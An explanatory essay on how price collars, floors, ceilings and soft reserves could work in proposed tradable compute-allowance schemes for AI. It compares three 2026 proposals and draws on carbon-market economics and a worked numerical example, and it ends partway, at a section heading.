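# Price Collars and Adjustment Bands in Tradable Compute-Allowance Schemes

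## Compute allowances and the proposals to trade them

In a tradable compute-allowance scheme, an authority limits how much AI computing firms may do in a given period, divides that amount into allowances, and lets firms buy and sell them. A compute allowance is the right to use a stated amount of AI computing, or to own a stated amount of chip capacity, during the period. The cap is the total number of allowances the authority plans to issue. Economists call this method cap-and-trade. Governments have mostly used it to limit pollution, as in the European Union's carbon allowance market, which opened in 2005.

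No government is known to run a tradable compute-allowance scheme. Proposals exist, including three from 2026 that differ on most points of design. They imitate carbon markets, where much of the experience concerns prices. A cap fixes the number of allowances and leaves the price to the market, so allowances can become nearly worthless when demand is weak and extremely expensive when it is strong. Carbon regulators have responded with a price floor (a price below which the authority will not sell), a price ceiling (a price at which it sells extra allowances), and a price collar, which combines the two. They have also used adjustment bands, which are ranges of prices or of unused allowances outside which a rule adds or withdraws supply. Some regulators let firms hand in cheaper outside credits (credits issued in another jurisdiction) in place of allowances. Whether any of these measures would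 suit compute depends on what a compute allowance is and how a scheme would handle it.

### One year of a scheme

Suppose an authority issues 1,000 allowances for 2030, each permitting 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the additions and multiplications that chips perform). Covered firms may then perform a total of 10^27 operations.

The authority can auction allowances or give them away. In an auction, firms bid for quantities at stated prices, and the authority fills the bids from the highest down until the allowances run out. Free allocation follows a formula, usually based on past activity or on what an efficient firm would need. Auctions raise public money, while free allocation leaves that money with the firms, which softens their opposition and weakens their reason to move abroad. Computing still has a cost under free allocation, because a firm that uses an allowance for a training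 run gives up the price it could have sold it for. There is an exception when a firm's use this year raises its free allocation in later years, and this applies to one of the 2026 proposals.

Firms can then trade their allowances. Suppose a laboratory with 300 allowances finds in the autumn that it will need 340. A cloud company with 200 expects to use only 150, so it sells the laboratory 40 and keeps the other 10 spare. The trade leaves the total number of allowances unchanged and shifts computing to the firm willing to pay more for it.

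Each firm meters its computing during the year, and an auditor or the authority checks the logs. After the year ends, the laboratory surrenders 340 allowances, which the authority then cancels. A firm that surrenders too few pays a penalty, and in the EU carbon market it also still owes the missing allowances. In a scheme where paying the penalty clears that debt, no firm will pay more for an allowance than the penalty, so once the price reaches that level, firms can exceed the cap by paying the penalty instead.

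If the rules permit banking, the cloud company can keep its 10 spare allowances for 2031 and do that much more computing then. Banking therefore limits firms' total computing over several years rather than in each year. For carbon dioxide, which does its harm by accumulating, the exact year of release makes little difference. The timing of computing may matter much more to a regulator worried about one very large training run in a particular year.

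### What to count

A compute regulator has several units to choose from, and the choice decides who has to surrender allowances.

- Training operations are the arithmetic that goes into making a model. The developer would surrender. Developers have the logs, but they can also split a large run into smaller ones to stay under a threshold.
- Inference operations are the arithmetic of running a finished model. The firm that serves the model to users would surrender.
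- Chip-hours are hours of running time on a chip. The data-centre operator could surrender, since it already bills by the hour. An hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one, so the authority needs conversion rates.
- Installed chips are capacity, busy or idle. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts other chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The owner would need an allowance for each unit in service. Inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can reconstruct a workload, but a count of chips reveals nothing about their use.

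In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes permits for training, measured in compute. He chooses compute because cloud providers already track its use to the GPU-hour (an hour on one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI work), whereas judging a model's content or capabilities is partly subjective. A regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are "high-stakes", and developers would need permits only for those runs.

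Another 2026 design, which calls its units AI Allowances, covers inference for consumers but not training. Its proponents want to cut energy use and help academics and small companies compete, and they fear that a cap on all AI computing would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. They also point to evidence that inference accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions. Firms above a set number of FLOPs would receive allowances in units of electric power, for instance ten allowances of one megawatt each, to use for inference over the year. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would find this coverage nearly backwards, because it exempts training and a laboratory's internal use of its own models for research.

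The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, uses installed hardware as its unit and requires permits for robots as well. It is a scenario written as a future history, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group, which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, offers the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. It gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and monitor the zones much as they monitor data centres.

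Plan A's case for counting hardware is that most AI compute is concentrated in a few places. 80,000 Hours reports the estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. No working scheme has tested either figure. Consumer devices are the obvious gap, since one buyer might gather enough of them to matter. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if consumer hardware production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments under Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to it, redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or both.

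### Who fixes the total

Christoph would have the regulator set an aggregate cap for each period, but offers no figure for it and no method of arriving at one. The AI Allowances design has a formula. A governing body gives firm *i* free allowances equal to

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

Here O_i is the firm's output, which in this setting means the operations it performs. B is a benchmark, the power that an efficient firm needs per operation. C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1. The governing body can raise C_i for a firm that runs on hydropower or might otherwise relocate, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or behaves as a monopolist. A firm that needs E_i watts per operation can then perform F_i = A_i / E_i operations. (A watt measures a rate of energy use, so O is best read as a rate too.)

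In a simple example, two firms each produce 100 units, with a benchmark of 1 megawatt per unit and an assistance factor of 1, so each receives 100 allowances. The efficient firm needs 0.8 megawatts per unit, so it uses 80 allowances and sells 20. The wasteful firm needs 1.2 megawatts per unit and buys those 20. So far the scheme looks like an ordinary market with a cap of 200 allowances.

If both firms double their output, the formula gives each of them 200 allowances, for a total of 400. If the governing body tightens the benchmark by a tenth at the same time, the total still rises to 360. In general, the total is B multiplied by the sum of O_i × C_i. Because the governing body chooses B and the C's while the firms choose the O's, nobody chooses the total.

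A falling benchmark does not necessarily reduce the number of operations firms may perform, although the proponents expect both to fall year after year as firms become more efficient. Substituting one equation into the other gives F_i = O_i × C_i × B / E_i. If the benchmark (B) and the firm's own power needs (E_i) fall at the same pace, B / E_i stays constant, and the firm may perform as many operations as before on less electricity.

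How loose this leaves the scheme depends on which period's output the governing body uses. The design does not specify the period, though it cites the EU's two-year rolling average as an example. If O is the current year's output, a firm at the benchmark always receives what it needs, however fast it grows. If O is an average of past output, the total is known when the year begins, and a firm that outgrows its history has to buy allowances. This constrains firms, tightly on some assumptions, but the total still depends on what they did before. A company can also build up its output while it is below the threshold for coverage and bring that output into the formula when it crosses.

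A rolling average also weakens the incentive to compute less. An extra unit of output this year raises the average by half a unit in each of the next two years, so a firm at the benchmark with an assistance factor of 1 gets back about as many allowances as it used to produce that unit. It still gains by using less power per operation but gains very little by performing fewer operations. In their proof that firms would cut back, the proponents treat each firm's allocation as constant, which leaves out this effect.

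Carbon regulators have faced the same difficulty. California calculates free allowances by multiplying output, a benchmark, an assistance factor and a cap adjustment factor that declines with the cap. The regulation sets the cap itself separately. A compute scheme could copy both the adjustment factor and the separate cap. Without them, the AI Allowances design is closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a limit on computing.

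Plan A includes a cap that rises steeply. In the scenario's text, the participating countries limit growth in total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year, and by 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. However, 80,000 Hours describes nations "capping growth at one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) use the same words, but their piece is a cross-post of the same summary, so it is not independent evidence.

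From 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, three years of fourfold annual growth would lead to 320 billion, compared with 40 billion if the stock doubled each year. The two rates most likely describe different things. The sentence about doubling immediately follows an estimate of GDP growth, about 85% in 2032–33, so it probably refers to the size of the economy, which would be restrained by limiting hardware. The fourfold figure is explicitly about robots and compute, so it is the better reading of the cap, though the summary's wording leaves some doubt.

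In the scenario, the cap quadruples every year but still binds because demand for automation grows even faster, and permits become the expensive constraint on expansion.

### Risk weights, audits and revenue

Christoph would weight compute by risk, whereas carbon schemes treat every tonne of carbon dioxide alike. Independent evaluations would help set a risk weight, a multiplier that makes a riskier training run surrender more allowances for the same amount of computing. A run that needs 100 allowances at a weight of 1 might need 80 with strong safeguards (a weight of 0.8) or 150 with poor ones (a weight of 1.5). If allowances sell for $1 million each, the better rating saves the developer $70 million, which gives it a reason to spend up to that much on evaluation and security. The amount of computing possible under a given cap would then vary with the mix of weights, which is a complication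 for anyone who wants the cap to fix that amount.

The timing of the evaluation is also a problem. Before a run starts, an evaluator can inspect a developer's security and past conduct but cannot test the model, which does not yet exist. Christoph does not specify when the evaluator would set the weight, or whether the developer would owe more allowances if the finished model proved more dangerous than expected. Christoph does acknowledge that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run, that developers might split their workloads to stay below the thresholds, and that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Christoph compares these problems to the ones bank regulators face with risk-weighted capital rules, and considers them manageable.

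Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors catch one evader in ten, a penalty has to exceed ten times the allowance price to deter a firm that considers only money. A penalty fixed in dollars therefore deters less as the allowance price rises.

Christoph proposes spending revenue from permit auctions on audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. Under Plan A, as *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes it, governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

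The scenario puts the price of a robot permit in 2032 on the order of $200,000, so 80 million permits would raise $16 trillion. The dividend that year is $45,000 per person, or about $15 trillion for some 340 million Americans. If permits last one year, robot permits alone would roughly cover the dividend. If they last for the life of the robot, most of the money arrives once, and later dividends would need another source of funding.

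### What the proposals leave out

| | AI Allowances | Christoph | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Power for consumer inference | Compute in high-stakes training runs | Installed chips, and robots |
| First distribution | Free, by formula | Auction | Auction |
| Total | Follows firms' output | Set by the regulator, no figure | Fourfold growth a year |
| Banking | Allowed | Not mentioned | None described |
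| Penalty for a shortfall | "Harsh", no rate | Escalating, no rate | None described |
| Price floor or ceiling | None | None | None described |
| Adjustment band | None | None | None described |
| Outside credits | No rule | No rule; mutual recognition of audits | None described |

The entries for Plan A need more caution than the others. The passage that sets its caps gives quantities and an expected price, and neither 80,000 Hours nor *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* mentions a rule to keep the price within bounds. But according to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario comes with more than a dozen supplements on implementation, and one of them could contain such a rule. The plan to regulate consumer chips if their production doubles resembles a trigger, but it would widen the scheme's coverage, not add or withdraw permits in response to a price.

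The omission is odd because Christoph opens with the early history of the EU carbon market, when regulators issued too many permits, the price crashed, and critics declared the experiment dead. By Christoph's account, regulators later fixed the problem by tightening the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47%. That fix required a political decision years after the damage, and Christoph proposes no rule that would work sooner in a compute market. Christoph also lists "questionable offsets" among the carbon market's problems but does not say whether a compute scheme should accept anything similar.

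Under Plan A, the government's budget would also depend on the permit price, because permit sales would fund a promised $45,000 for every citizen. If the price halved while the number of permits stayed the same, revenue would also halve, with no published price floor to stop the fall.

Exchanges plan to offer futures on the price of renting GPUs, which firms could use to protect themselves against price swings. These futures are easy to confuse with compute allowances, but they don't give the holder permission to compute. Suppose a laboratory expects to rent a million GPU-hours next year and buys futures for that amount at $2 an hour. If the rental price rises to $3, the contracts pay the laboratory $1 million, which offsets the higher rent. If the price drops to $1.50, it loses $500,000 on the contracts and saves as much on the rent. Its net cost is $2 an hour in both cases. A rival without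 any futures may still rent as many GPUs as it can afford. Traders could also write futures on compute allowances, as they do on carbon allowances. A firm could use those to fix the cost of complying with a cap, but the issuing authority would still determine the number of allowances.

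## A fixed quantity, a fixed price and the collar between them

A government that wants to limit AI computing can fix the quantity, by issuing a set number of allowances, or fix the price, by charging a set fee for each unit of computing. If it knew exactly what each additional unit was worth to firms, the choice would not matter, because it could calculate the fee that leads to any given total. In practice it has to estimate that value, and when the estimate is wrong, a fixed quantity leads to an unexpected price and a fixed fee leads to an unexpected amount of computing. A price collar splits the error between price and quantity, so the case for a collar depends on which kind of error does more harm.

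### Weitzman's formula

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a fixed price does better than a fixed quantity. His model treats whatever the government wants more of as a good, so it deals with clean air instead of pollution. For compute, the good is restraint, meaning the amount of computing that firms give up. Call this amount q. Its benefit B(q) is the harm avoided, and its cost C(q) is the value of the computing forgone. The government has to choose a single price or a single quantity before it learns the true cost. The expected advantage of the best price over the best quantity is then approximately

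Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

A positive Δ favours a fixed price and a negative Δ favours a fixed quantity. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of restraint (the cost of one more unit) rises as firms restrain themselves more. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is negative or zero, because each further unit of restraint avoids no more harm than the one before.
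- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, or the average squared error in the government's estimate of it.

The formula subtracts a loss from a saving. Under a fixed price, firms restrain themselves less when restraint turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But the amount of restraint then varies, and because the marginal benefit falls as restraint increases, a shortfall does more damage than an equal surplus prevents. The resulting loss averages σ²|B″|/(2C″²).

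Suppose the marginal cost rises by $2 million with each unit of restraint, and is equally likely to turn out $4 million above or below the estimate. A fixed price then lets restraint vary by 2 units in either direction, which saves $4 million on average compared with a fixed quantity. If the marginal benefit falls by $1 million per unit, this variation reduces the expected benefit by $2 million, so the fixed price is better by $2 million. If it falls by $5 million per unit, the variation reduces the expected benefit by $10 million, so the fixed quantity is better by $6 million.

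The slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost alone determine which instrument is better. Greater uncertainty about costs increases that instrument's advantage, so it is not in itself a reason to choose a price. A price is the riskier instrument. When marginal benefit falls very steeply or marginal cost is nearly flat, Δ becomes large and negative, because a small mistake in the price causes a large and damaging change in quantity. Δ is large and positive only when marginal cost is nearly flat and marginal benefit is flatter still. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of both slopes will often prefer quantities because they are safer.

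Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the formula unless benefits and costs tend to be high at the same time. When they do, a fixed price allows less restraint just when restraint is most valuable, which strengthens the case for a fixed quantity. This could easily happen with compute. A breakthrough that makes large models more useful raises the cost of giving up computing, and it may also make the models more dangerous. Under Weitzman's formula for correlated costs and benefits, a fixed quantity is better than a fixed price, even if marginal benefit is flat, when every $1 of unexpected marginal cost comes with more than 50 cents of unexpected marginal benefit.

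### Smooth harm and sudden harm

Some harms from computing rise roughly in proportion to use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which proposes AI Allowances, estimates that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily queries causes about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. Each additional query adds about the same amount, so B″ is close to zero and a fixed price has the advantage over a fixed quantity.

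Uncertainty about the demand for computing could make that advantage large. In 1992 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 would be between 8.8 and 15.1 billion tons of carbon. The highest projection, for more than thirty years ahead, was 1.7 times the lowest. If a compute regulator cannot tell whether demand will double or quadruple each year, its high forecast for three years ahead will be eight times its low forecast.

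*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) is the best-known application of Weitzman's argument to carbon. It simulated the world economy and climate under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and found an expected gain of $337 billion from the best carbon tax and $69 billion from the best permit system. The tax did well because carbon dioxide accumulates. In 1995 the atmosphere held about 760 billion tons of carbon, and annual emissions were around 10 billion. Cutting one year's emissions to zero would barely have changed the stock, so the last ton cut would have been worth about as much as the first.

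This five-to-one ratio should not be applied to compute, because the flat benefits behind it come from atmospheric chemistry. A year's computing can be a large share of all the computing ever done, and a single training run can produce a new capability within months.

Pizer's work also shows how rough Weitzman's formula can be. For 2010 alone, the formula estimated the tax's advantage at about $10 billion, while the full simulation estimated it at about $2.2 billion. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* points out that the early results of this kind assume straight-line marginal costs and benefits, and errors that shift the cost line up or down without changing its slope.

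A capability threshold is the opposite case. Suppose models are harmless below a certain amount of training compute and can do great damage above it. The marginal benefit of restraint is then enormous at the threshold and small elsewhere, so Weitzman's argument supports a fixed quantity. His examples include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence.

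However, total computing may be the wrong quantity to limit strictly. In the 2030 scheme imagined earlier, one laboratory could buy all 1,000 allowances and use all 10^27 operations on a single model without breaking the cap. If the danger comes from the largest run, the strict limit has to apply to individual runs. Whether the price should affect total computing is a separate question.

Computing is also only an input to capability. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, examined a similar gap in climate policy, where governments can cap emissions but the damage depends on temperature. He replaced his earlier damage curve with one in which warming does almost no harm up to 3 degrees and destroys the economy above 4. The quantity policy now beat the price policy by more than $600 billion. Yet both policies gained over $34 trillion by avoiding the catastrophe, so the difference was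 under 2%. He also tried steeper and gentler curves, and the quantity policy never gained more than 10% over the price policy in any of these cases.

Pizer gives two reasons. The first is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that the choice of instrument matters little by comparison. The second is that nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of carbon will cause, so the regulator has to set the cap stricter than it would usually need to be, as it does with a tax. He also shows that uncertainty about where the threshold lies spreads the expected damage over a wide range of temperatures, so the average damage curve looks almost smooth. He left this uncertainty out of his main simulations, and including it would have further weakened the case for quantity controls.

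Both reasons have counterparts in compute. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a cap on operations does not cap capability. Nobody can say with confidence where a dangerous threshold lies, either. But the tax in Pizer's model works because firms cut emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax. It also has to be high, starting at $35 per ton of carbon and passing $500 within fifty years. A developer that expects an enormous prize for finishing first might pay almost any fee a government would be willing to charge. Pizer's 10% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that thresholds always make quantity limits far better than taxes, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be for compute.

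### Combining the two

A regulator can use both instruments at once. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed issuing tradable pollution licences, charging a fee for each unit of pollution beyond a firm's licences, and paying a smaller subsidy for each unused licence. The fee caps the price of a licence, as a penalty that clears the debt would, and no firm would sell a licence for less than the subsidy, so the two payments form a price collar. Carbon regulators usually enforce their price collars through allowance sales instead.

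The best collar does at least as well as the best fixed quantity or fixed price, because both are special cases of a collar. A floor of zero with an unreachable ceiling is a plain cap, and a floor equal to the ceiling is a fixed price. Between these extremes, a collar roughly imitates a charge that rises with total computing, which a regulator would want if each additional unit of computing does more harm than the last. This advantage holds only for the best-chosen collar, and a badly placed one can be worse than no collar.

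Pizer tested a hybrid with a ceiling but no floor. Governments would issue permits for emissions at their 1990 level and sell unlimited extra permits at a fixed trigger price. Pizer (2002), in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, reports that a trigger of $50 per ton of carbon turns an expected loss of $3 trillion into a gain of $150 billion. The 1997 version gives results for a range of triggers:

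| Trigger price per ton of carbon | Expected gain, billions of 1989 dollars |
|---|---|
| $5 | 181 |
| $20 | 272 |
| $50 | 146 |
| $70 | −14 |
| $100 | −287 |
| $150 | −739 |
| No trigger | −3,359 |

Even the $100 trigger removes more than 90% of the expected loss, although governments would have had only about a one-in-four chance of selling any extra permits at that price in 2010. This is because most of the expected loss comes from a few extremely expensive outcomes, which the ceiling prevents.

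Part of this improvement comes from the strictness of the target. In Pizer's model, the best cap for 2010 was 13 billion tons, far above the 1990 level of 8.5 billion, so a rule that let emissions rise was certain to help. With well-chosen levels, the hybrid did only slightly better than the tax. For compute, the table supports using a price ceiling to protect against a cap that proves much too tight, assuming that exceeding the cap does no sudden harm.

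### A worked example

Bornstein and Bedi offer a mathematical model of a compute market that can show a collar at work, after one repair. In their model a firm performs x operations. More operations reduce its model's error, at a diminishing rate, and each costs an amount *a* for electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The firm can also buy or sell the right to perform an operation at a price *b*. In the simplest version, the firm does best by choosing

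x = √(1 / (a + b))

The two authors conclude that firms compute less under cap-and-trade than without it. But they take *b* as given, and the firm's allocation of allowances does not appear in the equation, so their result is the same as for a tax at rate *b*. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.0056, every firm performs 8 operations whether it receives 2 allowances or 12. If every firm received 12, every firm would want to sell 4 and none would buy.

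In a market, the price would move until firms wanted to use exactly the allowances available. To include this, let θ stand for the strength of demand, with 1 as the normal level, and suppose all firms are alike. A firm's best choice then satisfies θ/x² = a + b, so the allowance price is

b = θ/x² − a

as long as this is above zero. Set the cap at 8 per firm, the floor at 0.005 and the ceiling at 0.010, with *a* still at 0.01. The units are arbitrary. The table gives operations per firm when demand is half the normal level, normal and double, with the allowance price after each figure where there is one.

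| Demand | No scheme | Plain cap | Cap with collar | Fixed fee of 0.0056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.07, price 0 | 5.77, price 0.005 | 5.66 |
| θ = 1 | 10 | 8, price 0.0056 | 8, price 0.0056 | 8 |
| θ = 2 | 14.14 | 8, price 0.021 | 10, price 0.010 | 11.31 |

At normal demand the cap holds and the collar has no effect. When demand doubles, the price under a plain cap almost quadruples. The collar stops the price at 0.010, but to keep it there the authority has to sell 2 extra allowances per firm, which raises computing to 25% above the cap. When demand halves, firms want fewer allowances than the cap permits, so an allowance under the plain cap is worth nothing. With the collar's price floor, firms buy only 5.77 allowances each and the rest go unsold. In both cases, the amount of computing under the collar is between the amounts under the plain cap and the fixed fee.

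Whether this improves on the plain cap depends on how much harm each operation does. When demand is double the normal level, the 2 extra operations are together worth 0.05 to a firm and cost 0.02 to run, a net gain of 0.015 each. When demand is half the normal level, the floor prevents 1.3 operations with an average net value of about 0.002. If every operation does the same harm, and that harm is between these two net values, both bounds improve on the plain cap.

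Suppose harm jumps when computing passes 9.5 per firm. The plain cap keeps computing below that point however strong demand is, but sales at the ceiling price push it above. A jump in harm of more than 0.03 per firm outweighs the firms' entire gain from the ceiling.

### How a collar moves prices before they reach it

A price bound affects the market even when the price is far from it, because buyers think about what an allowance will be worth later. Suppose next year's demand is equally likely to be double or half the normal level. A risk-neutral buyer, one who cares only about the average outcome, will agree today to pay the average of the two possible prices for an allowance delivered next year.

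Under the plain cap, this forward price is the average of 0.0213 and zero, or 0.0106. With the collar, it is the average of 0.010 and 0.005, or 0.0075. The collar therefore reduces the forward price by 29% before anyone buys an allowance at either bound.

A floor alone would raise the forward price to 0.0131, and a ceiling alone would lower it to 0.005. The collar lowers the price in this example because the ceiling removes more from the top of the range than the floor adds at the bottom. With a higher floor or a higher ceiling, the collar could raise the price. In *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, the US Congressional Budget Office also expected a price floor to raise allowance prices in the near term.

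If firms can bank allowances, the forward price also affects how much computing they do now. Suppose this year's demand is normal and the current price is 0.0056. Under the plain cap, a firm could save an allowance it expects to be worth 0.0106 next year. Firms would therefore hold some back, compute less and bid up the current price until saving was no longer profitable. With the collar, they gain less from saving, so they save fewer allowances. The saved allowances would add to next year's supply and reduce the forward price somewhat in both cases. Murray, Newell and Pizer criticise several earlier comparisons of prices and quantities for failing to capture such trading across time.

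A laboratory deciding whether to invest in more efficient software faces a similar calculation. Under the plain cap, the allowances it saves by running fewer operations next year will be worth either a great deal or nothing. The collar lowers the average value of those savings but guarantees that they are worth something.

### How often the price sits at a bound

In the worked example, the cap determines the price only while demand is between 0.96 and 1.28 times the normal level. Below that range the price is at the floor, and above it the price is at the ceiling. The price may be at the floor or the ceiling most of the time, even if the regulator thinks of the collar as protection against rare extremes.

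In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) estimated how likely this was in California's carbon market, which opened in 2013. They used only information available before the market opened, to show what a regulator could have known when setting the cap. They first built a statistical model, using data from 1992 to 2010, of how far emissions might rise or fall by 2020 without the market. They then subtracted the reductions that would happen at any allowance price, mainly because of other regulations such as fuel-economy standards and renewable electricity mandates. Finally, they calculated how much further a carbon price could reduce emissions, using a range of estimates of how strongly energy users respond to prices.

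Borenstein and colleagues estimated a 95% probability that California's allowance price would be at or very near the floor in the period to 2020, a 4% probability that it would be at least high enough to release allowances from the state's reserve, and a less than 1% probability that it would settle in between. The price did stay at or close to the floor during the first five years. This was partly because the cap was looser than the state needed, but the team found that no other cap would have made a price in the middle likely. For a plausible version of the programme running to 2030 with a much stricter cap, the probabilities of a price at the floor and at the ceiling were closer to equal, but the probability of a price between them was still only 20%.

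The cause is that economic growth, weather and other regulations could change California's emissions far more than any politically acceptable carbon price could. The other regulations made this worse because nobody knew how much they would achieve, and because they required many of the cuts that firms would otherwise have made in response to the price. Giving manufacturers free allowances in proportion to their output, as the AI Allowances design would do for AI companies, also weakened the response to the price.

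These results are about carbon, but the same comparison can be made for compute. In the worked example, raising the allowance price from the floor to the ceiling reduces computing by only 13%, because the allowance is only part of an operation's cost. A response of that size is too small to offset demand that might double or halve. Real firms may respond to prices more or less strongly than the model assumes, and there is no compute market in which to measure their response. But demand for computing is probably harder to forecast than California's emissions were, which suggests that prices would end up at the floor or ceiling. Other constraints could have the effect that fuel standards had in California. If a shortage of chips or grid connections already keeps computing below the cap, firms have no use for the spare allowances and the price drops to the floor.

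If the price in a compute scheme is nearly always at the floor or the ceiling, the scheme is in practice a fee charged at one of two rates. Those two rates then matter more to firms than the cap does, even if the cap gets most of the public attention.

### Hard and soft collars

All of this assumes that the authority will sell as many allowances at the ceiling as firms want. *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system* (Fell, Burtraw and colleagues, 2012) calls this a hard collar. In a soft collar, the authority sells only from a limited reserve, and once the reserve is empty the price can rise above the ceiling. Murray and colleagues suggested such a limit as a compromise that might satisfy both those who want certainty about costs and those who want certainty about emissions.

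Fell's team compared the two in a carbon market model in which emissions and the cost of reducing them vary unpredictably over time. Enlarging the reserve always lowered the expected cost of compliance, but each enlargement helped less than the one before. The worked example has a similar pattern. When demand is double and the authority has no reserve, the price is 0.0213. A reserve of 1 allowance per firm lowers it to 0.0147, a drop of 0.0066. A second allowance per firm lowers it to the ceiling of 0.010, a drop of only 0.0047, and any further allowances would go unsold.

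The cost saving has to be weighed against the greater risk of missing the target. A hard collar contains costs but reduces the chance of meeting the long-term emission goal, according to *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System* from Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where Fell worked. A soft collar gives up some protection against high prices for more assurance of meeting the goal.

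In Resources for the Future's *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market*, Harrison Fell estimated that a traditional cap-and-trade programme as strict as the American climate bills of the time might cost around 15% more a year than a collar designed to achieve the same expected reductions. The comparison must hold expected reductions equal because a price ceiling can also lower costs by letting firms emit more. In the worked example, with double and half demand equally likely, average computing per firm is 7.9 with the collar and 7.5 under the plain cap, so a fair cost comparison would require a tighter collar.

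For compute, a soft collar is most useful when the regulator knows roughly where serious harm begins. If harm jumps at 9.5 operations per firm, a reserve of 1 on top of a cap of 8 gives firms some relief from high prices while keeping the total at 9 per firm or below. If the jump might lie anywhere between 7 and 15, even the cap of 8 may be too high, and each allowance in the reserve adds to the risk.

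## Price floors

An authority can enforce a price floor by refusing to sell allowances below it, charging firms the difference, buying allowances back, or withholding part of the supply when the price is low. Suppose again that the authority plans to issue 1,000 allowances for 2030. It sets a floor of $1 million, but demand turns out to be weak: firms want only 720 allowances at that price and would use only 880 if allowances were free. These are roughly the proportions in the worked example when demand is half its normal level. Holding the price at $1 million requires keeping 280 allowances out of use. The methods differ in who pays for this and who holds the 280 allowances afterwards.

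### Four ways to enforce a minimum

Carbon regulators mostly use an auction reserve price, the lowest bid they will accept. In the example, the authority sells 720 allowances at $1 million each and keeps 280, which it can cancel, store or offer again later. Buyers pay the authority $720 million, whereas an auction of all 1,000 without a reserve price would have raised almost nothing. But the reserve price applies only to the authority's own sales. If free allocation or banking leaves firms with more allowances than they want at $1 million, they will sell them to each other for less. Cheap outside credits can also push the price below the floor.

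A top-up charge is a payment on each unit of use that covers the gap between the market price and the floor. Here the authority issues all 1,000 allowances, the market price drops to zero, and firms pay the government $1 million for each allowance they use. They again use 720, but they now keep the 280 spare allowances and can save them for 2031 if the rules permit banking. The charge sets a minimum cost for computing but no minimum value for spare allowances.

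Britain introduced a cruder version, the Carbon Price Support, in 2013. It is a tax on fossil fuels burned in power stations, and generators paid it on top of the EU carbon allowance price. The government set the rate in advance, using futures prices to estimate the gap between the EU price and its target, so the combined price missed the target whenever the EU price moved in the meantime. In 2014 the government decided to freeze the rate at £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide from 2016, which made the tax a fixed surcharge regardless of the EU price. The tax also left the EU cap unchanged, so firms in other countries could use the allowances that British generators no longer needed.

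In a buy-back, the government offers to buy allowances at the floor price. In this case, taxpayers would pay $280 million for the 280 allowances. The subsidy for unused licences in Roberts and Spence's scheme works in much the same way. The market price cannot fall below the floor while the government keeps buying, but it can once the budget runs out. A buy-back would also pay efficient firms to compute more under the free allocation formula that Bornstein and Bedi propose. The efficient firm in the earlier example receives one allowance per unit of output and uses 0.8, so each extra unit of output would give it another 0.2 of an allowance to sell to the government, worth $200,000 at the floor price.

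The fourth method sets a higher minimum price for part of the supply. Resources for the Future's *Expanding the Toolkit* made the case for it in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the power-sector carbon market of north-eastern US states, which adopted it as the Emissions Containment Reserve. A compute authority might offer 900 allowances at $1 million or more and the last 100 only at $2 million or more. There are then three possible outcomes in a weak market:

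- If firms want 950 allowances at $2 million, the authority sells 950 at that price and withholds 50.
- If they want only 850 at $2 million, it withholds all 100, and the price falls until firms take the remaining 900.
- If they do not want 900 even at $1 million, the ordinary reserve price takes over and more allowances go unsold.

Withholding allowances raises the price firms pay for the ones they buy. RGGI does not offer the withheld allowances again, while Washington State's carbon law (*RCW 70A.65.140*) moves them into a reserve account. According to RGGI's *Auction 73 Tutorial* (2026), the reserve price for 2026 is $2.69 and the trigger for withholding is $8.41. States could withhold up to 8.4 million allowances during the year and had withheld none before the September auction. RGGI's withholding reserve will end after 2027 and be partly replaced by a minimum reserve price, according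 to IETA (2025), a business association for emissions trading.

### Why free allowances weaken an auction floor

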